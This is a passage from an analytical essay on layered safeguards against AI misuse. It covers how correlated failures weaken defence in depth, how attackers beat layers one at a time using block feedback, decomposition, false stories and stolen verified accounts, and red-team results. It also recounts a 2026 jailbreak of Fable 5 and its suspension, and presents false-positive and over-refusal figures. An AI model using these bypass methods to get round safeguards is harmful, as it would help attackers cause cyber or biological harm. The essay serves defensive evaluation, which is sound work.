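0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or 0.1%. This is fifty times better than the best layer alone.

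Now suppose that 2% of attempts defeat all three layers for one shared reason, and that the layers are still independent for the other 98%. The share that gets through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

or about 2%, roughly twenty times as many as before. Almost all of these successes come from the shared failure, so improving a single layer hardly helps. Halving the output classifier's failures reduces the total from 2.10% to 2.05%. Adding a fourth layer that passes 10% of attempts does almost nothing if it has the same weakness, but it reduces the total to about 0.2% if it does not.

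Shared weaknesses are often a matter of degree. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that check the same input:

share passing both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each layer lets through, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 when they are independent. If the layers let through 10% and 5%, and their failures are independent, 0.5% gets past both. A correlation of only 0.3 raises that to about 2.5%.

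A provider can't measure ρ once and rely on the result, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses the layers share, whereas machine faults mostly happen by chance. An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that defence in depth is unlikely to be sufficient on its own because it focuses on preventing accidents. The 2% in the example is also an average over many methods of attack. A method that exploits a shared weakness may work nearly every time, including for anyone who copies it.

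The combined failure rate also depends on how a provider connects the layers. Multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if any layer can block a request by itself. A cascade blocks a request only if both of its classifiers flag it. If two independent classifiers each miss 5% of attacks, together they miss 0.25% when either can block a request, but 9.75% when both must flag it. A cascade therefore stops fewer attacks than its second classifier would alone.

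*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a defence that began with a similar arrangement. A classifier decided which requests were risky enough to need the other safeguards. In a standard test, it cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, so they reached the model with no defence. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied both remaining layers to every request.

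A layer also has to receive the information that reveals an attack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with assumed failure rates. When a user types a malicious instruction, the model alone fails to stop 40% of attempts, and adding an input filter and an output filter reduces this to 6%. When the instruction is in a retrieved document, adding the input filter only reduces the rate from 80% to 76%, because the filter does not check retrieved text. None of the three layers stops users from retrieving documents they have no right to read, but access controls on the documents reduce that failure rate to 2%. Real systems can fail in the same way, which is one reason to be wary of judging protection by the number of layers.

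### Attackers can try again

At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success is 10% in 100 independent attempts and 63% in 1,000. If a shared failure lets 2% of attempts through, the average falls to 50 attempts, and the chance of success in 100 attempts rises to 87%. An attacker who automates writing and sending prompts can make that many attempts in an afternoon unless the provider limits them.

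These figures assume that a failed attempt gives the attacker no useful information. If the system reveals which layer objected, the attacker may be able to work on one layer at a time. In the three-layer example, it takes 10 attempts on average to find something that passes the input classifier, 20 to get past the model's refusals and 5 to get past the output classifier. If the attacker can solve the layers separately and then combine the solutions, the expected total is

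1/0.10 + 1/0.05 + 1/0.20 = 10 + 20 + 5 = 35

compared with 1,000 without that information. The difficulties now add instead of multiplying. If a provider suspends accounts after 20 failed attempts, an attacker who learns nothing from failures would need about 50 accounts, while one who can solve the layers separately would need two.

This is close to a worst case, because a method that beats one layer can make it harder to beat another. Disguising a question to confuse a classifier may also confuse the model. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's science scores fell when questions were disguised. But Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 experiment in which another team defeated a set of safeguards by breaking its stages one after another.

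Commercial products often reveal which layer blocked a request. In Claude's apps, a notice that the chat has switched to a weaker model means a classifier flagged the request, while a refusal from the model itself appears as an ordinary reply. If an answer stops partway, an output check probably blocked it. A provider could hide these differences by giving the same vague message every time, but honest users would then find it harder to rephrase a blocked question or apply for the right kind of access. A reasonable compromise would be to explain an account's first few blocks and give less detail as they accumulate.

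### False positives add up

A harmless request has to pass every layer too. If three layers wrongly block 0.5%, 0.5% and 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the total is

1 − (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.99) ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. Agents suffer most from this because one task can involve many requests. If false positives fell at random, an agent that made 100 harmless requests would have an 87% chance of at least one interruption, the same chance that an attacker has of getting through in 100 attempts at 2% each.

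When layers block the same harmless requests, the total false positive rate is lower, and it would be only 1% here if the overlap were complete. But overlap can be a bad sign for security, because layers that flag the same words may also miss the same attacks. A layer that uses different information will tend to add both more protection and more false positives.

Layers can also interact in ways that separate tests do not predict. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. When the safeguards ran one at a time, the system refused 60 of the requests at least once. When all seven ran together, it refused 83. The increase occurred because some safeguards changed the model's instructions or input, which affected how the model and the other safeguards behaved.

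### What defeats several layers at once

Decomposition, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, is the best-documented shared failure in current systems. All ten breaks that Anthropic accepted in Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1 relied on it. The model and its classifiers failed together because they all received the same innocent-looking text for each piece. Another text-based check would probably have failed too, unless it had access to the other pieces.

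A false story can have a similar effect. If a user claims to be testing a client's server, the lie may persuade both the model and a classifier that judges the whole exchange. A provider can keep the story from the last check by showing it only the answer. The defence that dropped its risk gate does this by asking the same model to examine its output in a new context, without the user's story. However, this check has the same weakness as Anthropic's 2025 output classifier, which judged answers without their questions. Using both kinds of check would cover more attacks than using either alone, but would also produce more false positives.

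Related models may also share blind spots, and Anthropic uses its own models to train its classifiers. If models from one company tend to overlook the same dangerous technique, the classifier's training data may leave it out and the main model may fail to refuse it. This is plausible, but there is little public evidence about how often it happens.

Alotaibi and Ahmed expected something similar in their own experiment because all seven safeguards protected the same model, but most of the correlation came from the requests. Some harmful requests were easy to get answered and others were hard, regardless of the safeguard. Adjusting for that difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation among the six weaker safeguards, and the remainder was too small to distinguish from chance. A provider may therefore gain less from replacing one text filter with a different kind than from working on the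 subjects where every layer is weak.

A stolen account can defeat several layers at once, because a thief with a verified login passes the identity check and faces weaker filters. A software fault can do the same if several safeguards depend on one login service or network. OpenAI says it has redesigned its research network so that a single compromise does not open a route to the internet. The redesign is meant to prevent a shared failure, but it protects more against escaping models and intruders than against misuse by customers.

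Company policy is a less visible shared cause of failure. The same company decides what the model should refuse, what its classifiers should flag and which customers should have fewer restrictions. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, all these measures serve a single judgement about how much risk is acceptable. If the company overlooks a type of harm when making that judgement, every layer can work as intended and still allow it.

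Anthropic disclosed a policy gap of this kind in its safeguards of May 2025. It assumed that a novice making a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it designed and assessed its protections mainly against such sustained help. It acknowledged that protection was lower if a small amount of guidance would be enough. More classifiers built on the same assumption would not have closed the gap. Outside review might close it if the reviewers can question the assumption as well as test the software.

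### Verified users often have fewer layers

An identity check often partly replaces the other layers instead of adding to them, because users who pass it no longer face some of the refusals or classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the examples of safety researchers who use a model with less refusal training and verified medical researchers who can discuss pathogens more freely. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it allowed some vetted customers to use models without its real-time classifiers.

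The difference is large. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the filters pass 0.1% of them, and an identity check admits 1% of attackers. Suppose also that if the check replaces the filters, an attacker who passes it gets an answer every time.

| Protection | Chance that an attacker gets at least one answer | Average number of answers per attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Filters alone | 63% | 1 |
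| Identity check in place of filters | 1% | 10 |
| Identity check as well as filters | 0.6% | 0.01 |

Replacing filters with an identity check stops many more attackers, because a rejected impostor cannot reword the application a thousand times. But the few who get in have an unrestricted model, so the average number of harmful answers is ten times higher. The identity check looks better for protecting a secret that is dangerous after one disclosure. It is less clear which is better when harm grows with every answer, as it may in a long hacking campaign.

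The table also presents the two routes as alternatives, but a provider usually runs both, and an attacker who fails the identity check can still attack the public model. Verified access therefore adds a route without directly making the public one safer. It can help indirectly, because a provider that serves professionals separately can more freely tighten the public filters. This is a good reason to offer verified access, but only if the provider does tighten those filters or keeps them tight.

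Anthropic's rules in 2025 required it to show that the alternative controls for trusted users provided equivalent assurance. Those controls included vetting, secure logins, monitoring and retained records. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) judged that attackers were unlikely to exploit an exemption, for example by stealing a customer's API key. The published version describes the controls but does not report a test of them. Someone who stole a login to the current cyber programme would still face the biology filters.

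Monitoring matters more on these accounts because they have fewer other safeguards, but these customers may also object to it most strongly. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that users who handle classified information might need access controls without detailed monitoring. If such a user also has weaker refusals and no classifiers, the provider depends almost entirely on having admitted the right person and on that person keeping control of the account.

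### Tests of combined safeguards

Anthropic published its 2025 report to justify the protections on Claude 4, which belonged to a stricter category, AI Safety Level 3. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and used classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. Behind these, it had a bug bounty, slower classifiers that looked for successful jailbreaks, contractors who searched black markets for jailbreaks and stolen keys, and plans for rapid repair.

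Much of the evidence came from the public demonstration of February 2025, in which four people got the system to answer all eight forbidden questions. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The last question alone took each of them at least three hours. The answers they obtained usually contained less detail than those of an unguarded model, although Anthropic notes that they moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass. The system that Anthropic released had smaller classifiers, which were required to block fewer harmless requests, so it could have been easier to defeat than the one they attacked.

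Anthropic also tested the repair process, a layer that most laboratory studies leave out. The company divided about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks by date and trained a new classifier on variations of the older half. Attacks in the newer half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deployment could take days. On one set of advanced biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

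On this basis Anthropic predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. The gaps would disrupt someone who needed continuous help for weeks, but would hinder an attacker less if they saved the hardest questions for days when a jailbreak worked.

These results support the system as a whole but do not show how much each layer contributed. Anthropic's earlier test of machine-written jailbreaks gives a somewhat better idea. The model's refusals alone stopped only 14% of the attacks, and adding classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. There is no result for classifiers around a model without refusal training, so refusals could have contributed anything from almost nothing to about 14 percentage points.

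Reflection AI's test of its cyber probe gives some evidence that the Beam model and the probe fail independently. The probe missed 6.8% of the jailbreaks that had already defeated the model, almost the same as the 6.9% of harmful passages it missed in ordinary test sessions. Prompts that defeated the model were apparently no better than average at avoiding the probe. But the two figures come from different datasets, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe. A shared weakness would be most likely to emerge if the attacker could adapt.

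Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the most direct comparison, testing defenses with and without the strongest layer. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with seven safeguards and used an automated attacker that knew which safeguards it faced. The attacker pursued 100 harmful tasks in three runs. The researchers also measured refusals of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

| Safeguards running | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
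|---|---|---|
| None added | 74% | 8% |
| The best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% | 20% |
| All six weaker safeguards | 57% | 82% |
| The guard classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The six weaker safeguards worked better together than the best of them did alone. The researchers would have predicted a success rate of 47% from the separate results, so the whole system achieved less than half of the expected improvement against an attacker. None of the four pairs they tested performed better than its stronger member.

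Adding the six weaker safeguards to the guard classifier made no measurable difference to security. The gap between 3% and 2% was two attacks out of 300. But refusals of harmless requests more than tripled. The additions didn't measurably improve security partly because four of the seven safeguards did almost nothing against these attacks, which left about three effective layers. On 800 shared attack prompts, two of the four blocked none, one blocked 7 and another blocked 30.

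The results were similar on a second model, Llama 2, which refuses more readily. The six weaker safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 5.3% for the best one alone. None of 300 attacks got past all seven, but the system also refused every harmless request in the test.

Both models are old and small, and the safeguards are much simpler than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. More generally, a developer cannot calculate the strength of a combined system from tests of its parts. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing components separately and together, because separate tests locate a weak component and combined tests can expose problems that appear only when working components interact.

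### One strong layer or several weaker ones

The guard classifier, the only layer worth keeping judging by the table alone, did worse against a second attack, which used another language model to rewrite the requests and made only about a thirtieth as many attempts. This attack got past the classifier 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. A simple instruction reminding the model to refuse was useless against the first attack, which succeeded 75% of the time, but the second attack got past it only 7% of the time.

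The second attack was weaker overall, succeeding 22% of the time with no safeguards, and a longer search might have raised the 7%. Even so, the best single safeguard against one attack was not the best against the other. I think this is the strongest argument for layering in their results, because a provider does not know which attack will come next, and a second layer gives some protection if the first was the wrong choice.

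An extra layer is worth adding only if it covers something the existing layers don't. A second text classifier trained on the same examples adds little, whereas a gateway that checks a signed list of addresses uses information that no prompt can change. Some of the most independent layers are outside the AI company. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* includes controls on the materials needed for an attack, and the Frontier Model Forum mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA. A jailbreak that defeats every safeguard around a model does not help the user get a suspicious order past a DNA supplier.

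One strong mechanism is better than several layers when it removes the route to harm instead of judging each request. A gateway that controls the only connection to a network does this, and so would a model that lacks the dangerous capability, if methods such as GRAM worked at commercial scale. A single mechanism is also easier to test and produces fewer false positives. However, its developers measure its failure rate using only the attacks they thought to try, so one new method of attack can make that rate meaningless.

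Providers could answer much of this question by publishing attack results for the same model with no added safeguards, with each layer alone, with each layer removed in turn, and with all layers running. Attackers would need time to adapt to each arrangement, because prompts that defeat one layer are weak evidence of what someone could achieve against the whole system. The results should include the hours needed for a first success and the number of harmless requests blocked. Providers should tell only half the attackers which layer stopped them, to measure how much that information helps. A separate trial should start from a stolen verified account, with the filters that the provider normally removes for verified users turned off.

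A few hundred attempts could be enough to detect a large shared failure. If 2% of attacks got through, the chance that 200 independent attempts would all fail is about 2% (0.98^200), so seeing no successes would be good evidence against a shared failure of that size. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would be well placed to compare systems with and without particular layers, because they could apply the same attacks to several companies' systems. If removing any one layer made successful attacks much more common, and the layers produced a tolerable number of false positives, the case for layering would be strong. If removing all but one layer changed little, providers would do better to improve that layer and stop subjecting users to the others.

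## How much one bypass matters

An attack success rate counts every bypass equally, although one may unlock a routine task and another may unlock a whole class of cyberattacks. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a single bypass was, and the public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days.

### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand, and the government had not objected.

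Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon phoned administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share its report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

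The administration and Anthropic dispute what happened next. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's claim that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 pm on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and offered no details of the threat. In both accounts, Anthropic kept the models running after officials asked it to withdraw them, but the accounts differ on whether the company knew enough to fix the bypass.

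That evening the government imposed export controls on both models. These controls treat giving a technology to any noncitizen as an export, even inside the United States (Kahn 2026, Fortune). The order therefore covered foreign customers, foreign residents and some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A provider that had already verified its users' nationality could have kept serving some of them.

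On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because the government could name the organisations that would use it.

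### Two readings of Amazon's finding

Officials worried about the capabilities behind the safeguards. Sacks described the bypass as a break in the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, a small breach of a very dangerous model's safeguards is worse than a large breach of a weaker model's, because nobody knows how much further the next attacker will get. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, makes a similar argument in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so if people could easily defeat those safeguards, Fable might be dangerous enough to justify intervention.

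Anthropic instead examined what the bypass had produced and found that many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* calls the flaws minor and previously known. It argues that if governments recalled models over narrow bypasses like this one, every leading developer would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

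Many security professionals took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn quotes her as concluding that the model had given the kind of help defenders most need, and that any attempt to block such help "would only weaken the model for defense". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. It had just over 40 signatures on 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Stamos accepted that Fable's output could give an attacker a blueprint for breaking into a system, but said only the Mythos models could turn such blueprints into fully autonomous attacks.

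The signatories had good reason to say that this output gave attackers little help. Their broader claim, that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, is harder to accept, because Anthropic says that Mythos 5 does both better than any other model. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but Amazon and the government could have repeated the test because those models were already available.

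The UK AI Security Institute's result supports the officials better than Amazon's does. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes the institute's head of red-teaming, who reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak on the day of Fable's release. The institute's testers needed a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get Fable to carry out several malicious steps as an agent.

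Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with the institute's result. It also said that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the safety margin or borderline requests, which is harder to reconcile with malicious actions over several steps. That claim could still be true if the institute's testers got only what weaker models would also provide, but checking this would require the outputs. SiliconANGLE could not establish whether the institute's work influenced the order.

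A short suspension can be reasonable while a developer finds out how far a bypass reaches, because a leaked exploit, unlike a suspension, can't be undone. This order was much broader than that purpose required. It covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had fewer safeguards and did not need a bypass. It also restricted access by nationality, which had nothing to do with Amazon's technique. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain lost access overnight.

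### What the repair achieved

Anthropic's new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but that is weak evidence that it will block the next technique. Anthropic says that in the few cases that still get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The repair caused more false positives for legitimate users doing routine coding. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that within days of the model's return, some users also complained about blocked questions in basic biology. Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix this weakness. She was wrong about the specific technique, but right that blocking it would make the model less useful for defence.

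CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of defences that the government had just treated as inadequate. Both judgements can be right, because a strong system can still have a narrow gap. But Anthropic reported the testers' verdict without the test results that outsiders would need to assess it. The Center for AI Safety reports that, shortly before Fable's release, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

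### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had developed with Glasswing partners to rate bypasses. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the bypass on four axes and adds the scores. The table applies the axes to Amazon's finding.

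| Axis | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Low to moderate: several flaws, but an exploit for only one |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn it into an attack | Fairly high: simple to use, though the researchers did some of the later work by hand |
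| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | High, because press reports soon described it |

Since the levels rise exponentially, adding the scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying factors. A technique that gives twice the help on twice as many targets is about four times as dangerous. But if a technique gives no capability gain, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy the technique is to find and use.

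For other findings, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise. They may do so if, for example, a narrow technique has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to repair the weakness. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which rates CJS-4, the top of the scale, and a database attack taken from common tutorials, which rates CJS-0, the bottom.

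Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same bypass today is CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly warns that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

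By these rules Amazon's finding is CJS-0, but that rating depends heavily on the score for capability gain. Anthropic showed that weaker models could produce the same results, but not that they could do so as quickly or as reliably as Fable. If Fable saved an expert several days, an assessor might give the finding one point for capability gain, and the points for ease and discoverability would then count in full. Success rates and working times for each model would settle whether the finding earns that point.

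The UK institute's result might well score higher for severity than the finding that led to Fable's withdrawal, though it attracted much less attention. It produced malicious actions over several steps, which suggests more capability gain and perhaps more breadth. It would lose points on the other two axes, because specialists spent days developing the technique and did not publish it.

Severity scores can hide growing risk when they are measured against rival AI models. If every developer releases whatever its competitors have already released, each bypass can score zero while the ability available to attackers keeps growing. The scale would also be more useful if assessors scored each bypass separately against hosted models and downloadable ones. Someone who switches from Fable to GPT-5.5 still faces another company's filters and records, but someone who downloads a model faces neither.

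A common scale would make it easier to see where people disagree. With one, officials could have said in June whether they disputed the capability gain, or accepted a low score but acted because they feared what a later bypass might give access to. They would still have had to decide which level justifies withdrawing a model.

### Open-weight models, distillation and theft

Blocking an ability in the best model achieves little if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without any of the provider's controls. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and trail the leading American ones by some months. Stamos argued in June that they were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws.

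Access controls on Fable mostly burden defenders when open models already have the ability being restricted, because defenders are more likely than criminals to obey the rules. This is why Anthropic lets Fable find flaws that other models can find. Controls are more useful for abilities that only the leading models have, and they stay useful as long as the lead lasts.

One model's lead over another can differ a great deal between tasks. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report, but that does not show it can run an entire attack. According to Kahn, Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks the UK institute uses to test hacking ability. A provider could therefore stop blocking simple flaw-finding but still restrict autonomous attacks.

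Distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) can shorten the lead. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official describes distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the developers call it one factor among several.

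Safeguards against cyberattacks do not necessarily prevent distillation. A filter can keep exploit code out of the answers a rival collects, but the rival can still learn from millions of ordinary programming answers, and much of the skill of finding flaws is programming skill. Limits on volume, monitoring for accounts that work together, and identity checks should do more to prevent distillation, because a company needs a very large number of answers to train a model. These measures could lengthen the lead considerably if the US official is right, but if distillation is a minor factor, Chinese developers will catch up almost as quickly without it.

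If someone stole a model's weights, any lead over them would end immediately. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so stealing the weights behind the public product would also give the thief the abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. A narrow bypass on a monitored account is a small loss by comparison. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal.

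### What the delay is worth

Even if attackers will eventually get these abilities, supporters of access controls can argue that a delay gives defenders time to prepare. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes a version of this argument for AI as a whole, calling for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* applies similar reasoning to software. It describes a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread, and urges every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first.

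The value of the delay depends on how much defenders get done. Suppose a new model can find a certain stock of serious flaws, and defenders repair a share r of the remaining ones each month. After T months, the share still open to attack is

(1 − r)^T

If defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a six-month delay leaves about 53% unrepaired (0.9^6). If the controls that create the delay also slow defenders to 5% a month, six months leaves 74% (0.95^6). That is almost the same as a three-month delay at the full rate (73%, or 0.9^3), so doubling the delay gains nothing if it also halves the repair rate.

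Verified access is therefore important, because a provider that restricts the public model and gives defenders the full one can delay attackers longer without slowing repairs. For two weeks, the June order instead took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it to find flaws. Stamos objected on similar grounds, saying that China was already using and stockpiling vulnerabilities. Controls on American products do little to delay a state that has capable models of its own.

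Access to a better model does not guarantee faster repairs. Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws, but Anthropic admits that this did not reduce cyber risk enough. Someone still has to write, test and install each fix, and a hospital cannot shut down its systems whenever a patch arrives. OpenAI recommends alternative protections for systems that operators cannot patch without disrupting essential services, and money and practical help for operators that lack staff. Where repair is the bottleneck, this help could be more useful than another improvement in finding flaws.

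Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a slowdown in one country can provide enough time, arguing that making the risks very small would take many years and that the US lead over China is much shorter. The argument is mainly about keeping superintelligent AI under control, which is a much harder problem than repairing software. A lead of several months would help little if the work takes many years, but it could be very useful to a power company that needs three months to replace a vulnerable system.

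In biology, defenders have no equivalent of a software patch that they can install everywhere within months. They could use the time gained by access controls to develop vaccines and to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which several heads of AI companies called for in an open letter in June. These projects take longer than patching software, so a short delay helps less. But a bypass could also do far more harm, which is a reason to accept stricter controls even if they gain only a little time.

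### The November pause

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause pushed back some launches and will last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were not yet good enough for more capable models. Amodei also said that Anthropic had separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan reports that this delay is meant to give the company time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

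Anthropic's position in November is consistent with its objection in June. Amazon's bypass exposed abilities that weaker models already had, but a similar bypass of a much stronger model might expose something new. However, the pause is a partial concession to the officials' argument. If a model's abilities are dangerous enough, doubts about its filters can justify keeping it from the public before anyone has used a bypass to cause harm.

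Delaying a launch is also less disruptive than recalling a product. A hospital that has never used the new model doesn't have to rebuild its systems if the release is two months late. Defenders still lose some benefit, but Anthropic can give them the new model through verified access while general release is paused. The larger weakness is that the pause is voluntary, so it delays attackers only until another company releases a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

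### Evidence that would settle the argument

The June suspension created a rough natural experiment, because Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5 on 12 June and some US organisations regained it on 26 June while others waited longer. Anthropic could ask both groups how many serious flaws they found and repaired before, during and after the suspension. The groups differ in other ways, and two weeks is too short to detect a change in attacks, but the comparison would help show how much defensive work stops when defenders lose access to a model.

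Anthropic could run a better test using the queue for verified access. Applicants for its Red Team tier wait more than two weeks for a decision. If Anthropic admitted equally qualified firms in random order, it could compare how quickly firms with access and firms still waiting repaired serious flaws. No firm's expected wait would have to increase.

Measuring how long restricted models stay ahead of open-weight models requires running the same tests on both. CAISI and the UK institute could give them a fixed set of tasks, from finding a simple flaw to completing an attack, and publish how many months the open models took to catch up and how much each success cost. If open models caught up on finding simple flaws within two months but took a year to catch up on completing attacks, developers should stop blocking requests to find simple flaws and concentrate on blocking complete attacks.

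When a restricted model finds flaws, the most useful figure researchers could collect is the share of affected organisations that install a fix before an open model can find the same flaws. If 80% did so, the delay would have prevented a great deal of exposure, which would justify some false positives. If only 10% did, the controls would mostly have postponed the danger. Researchers could then check attack records to see whether criminals began using the unrepaired flaws once open models caught up. If they did not, difficulty finding flaws was probably never what held them back, and restricting that ability protected less than its supporters hoped.
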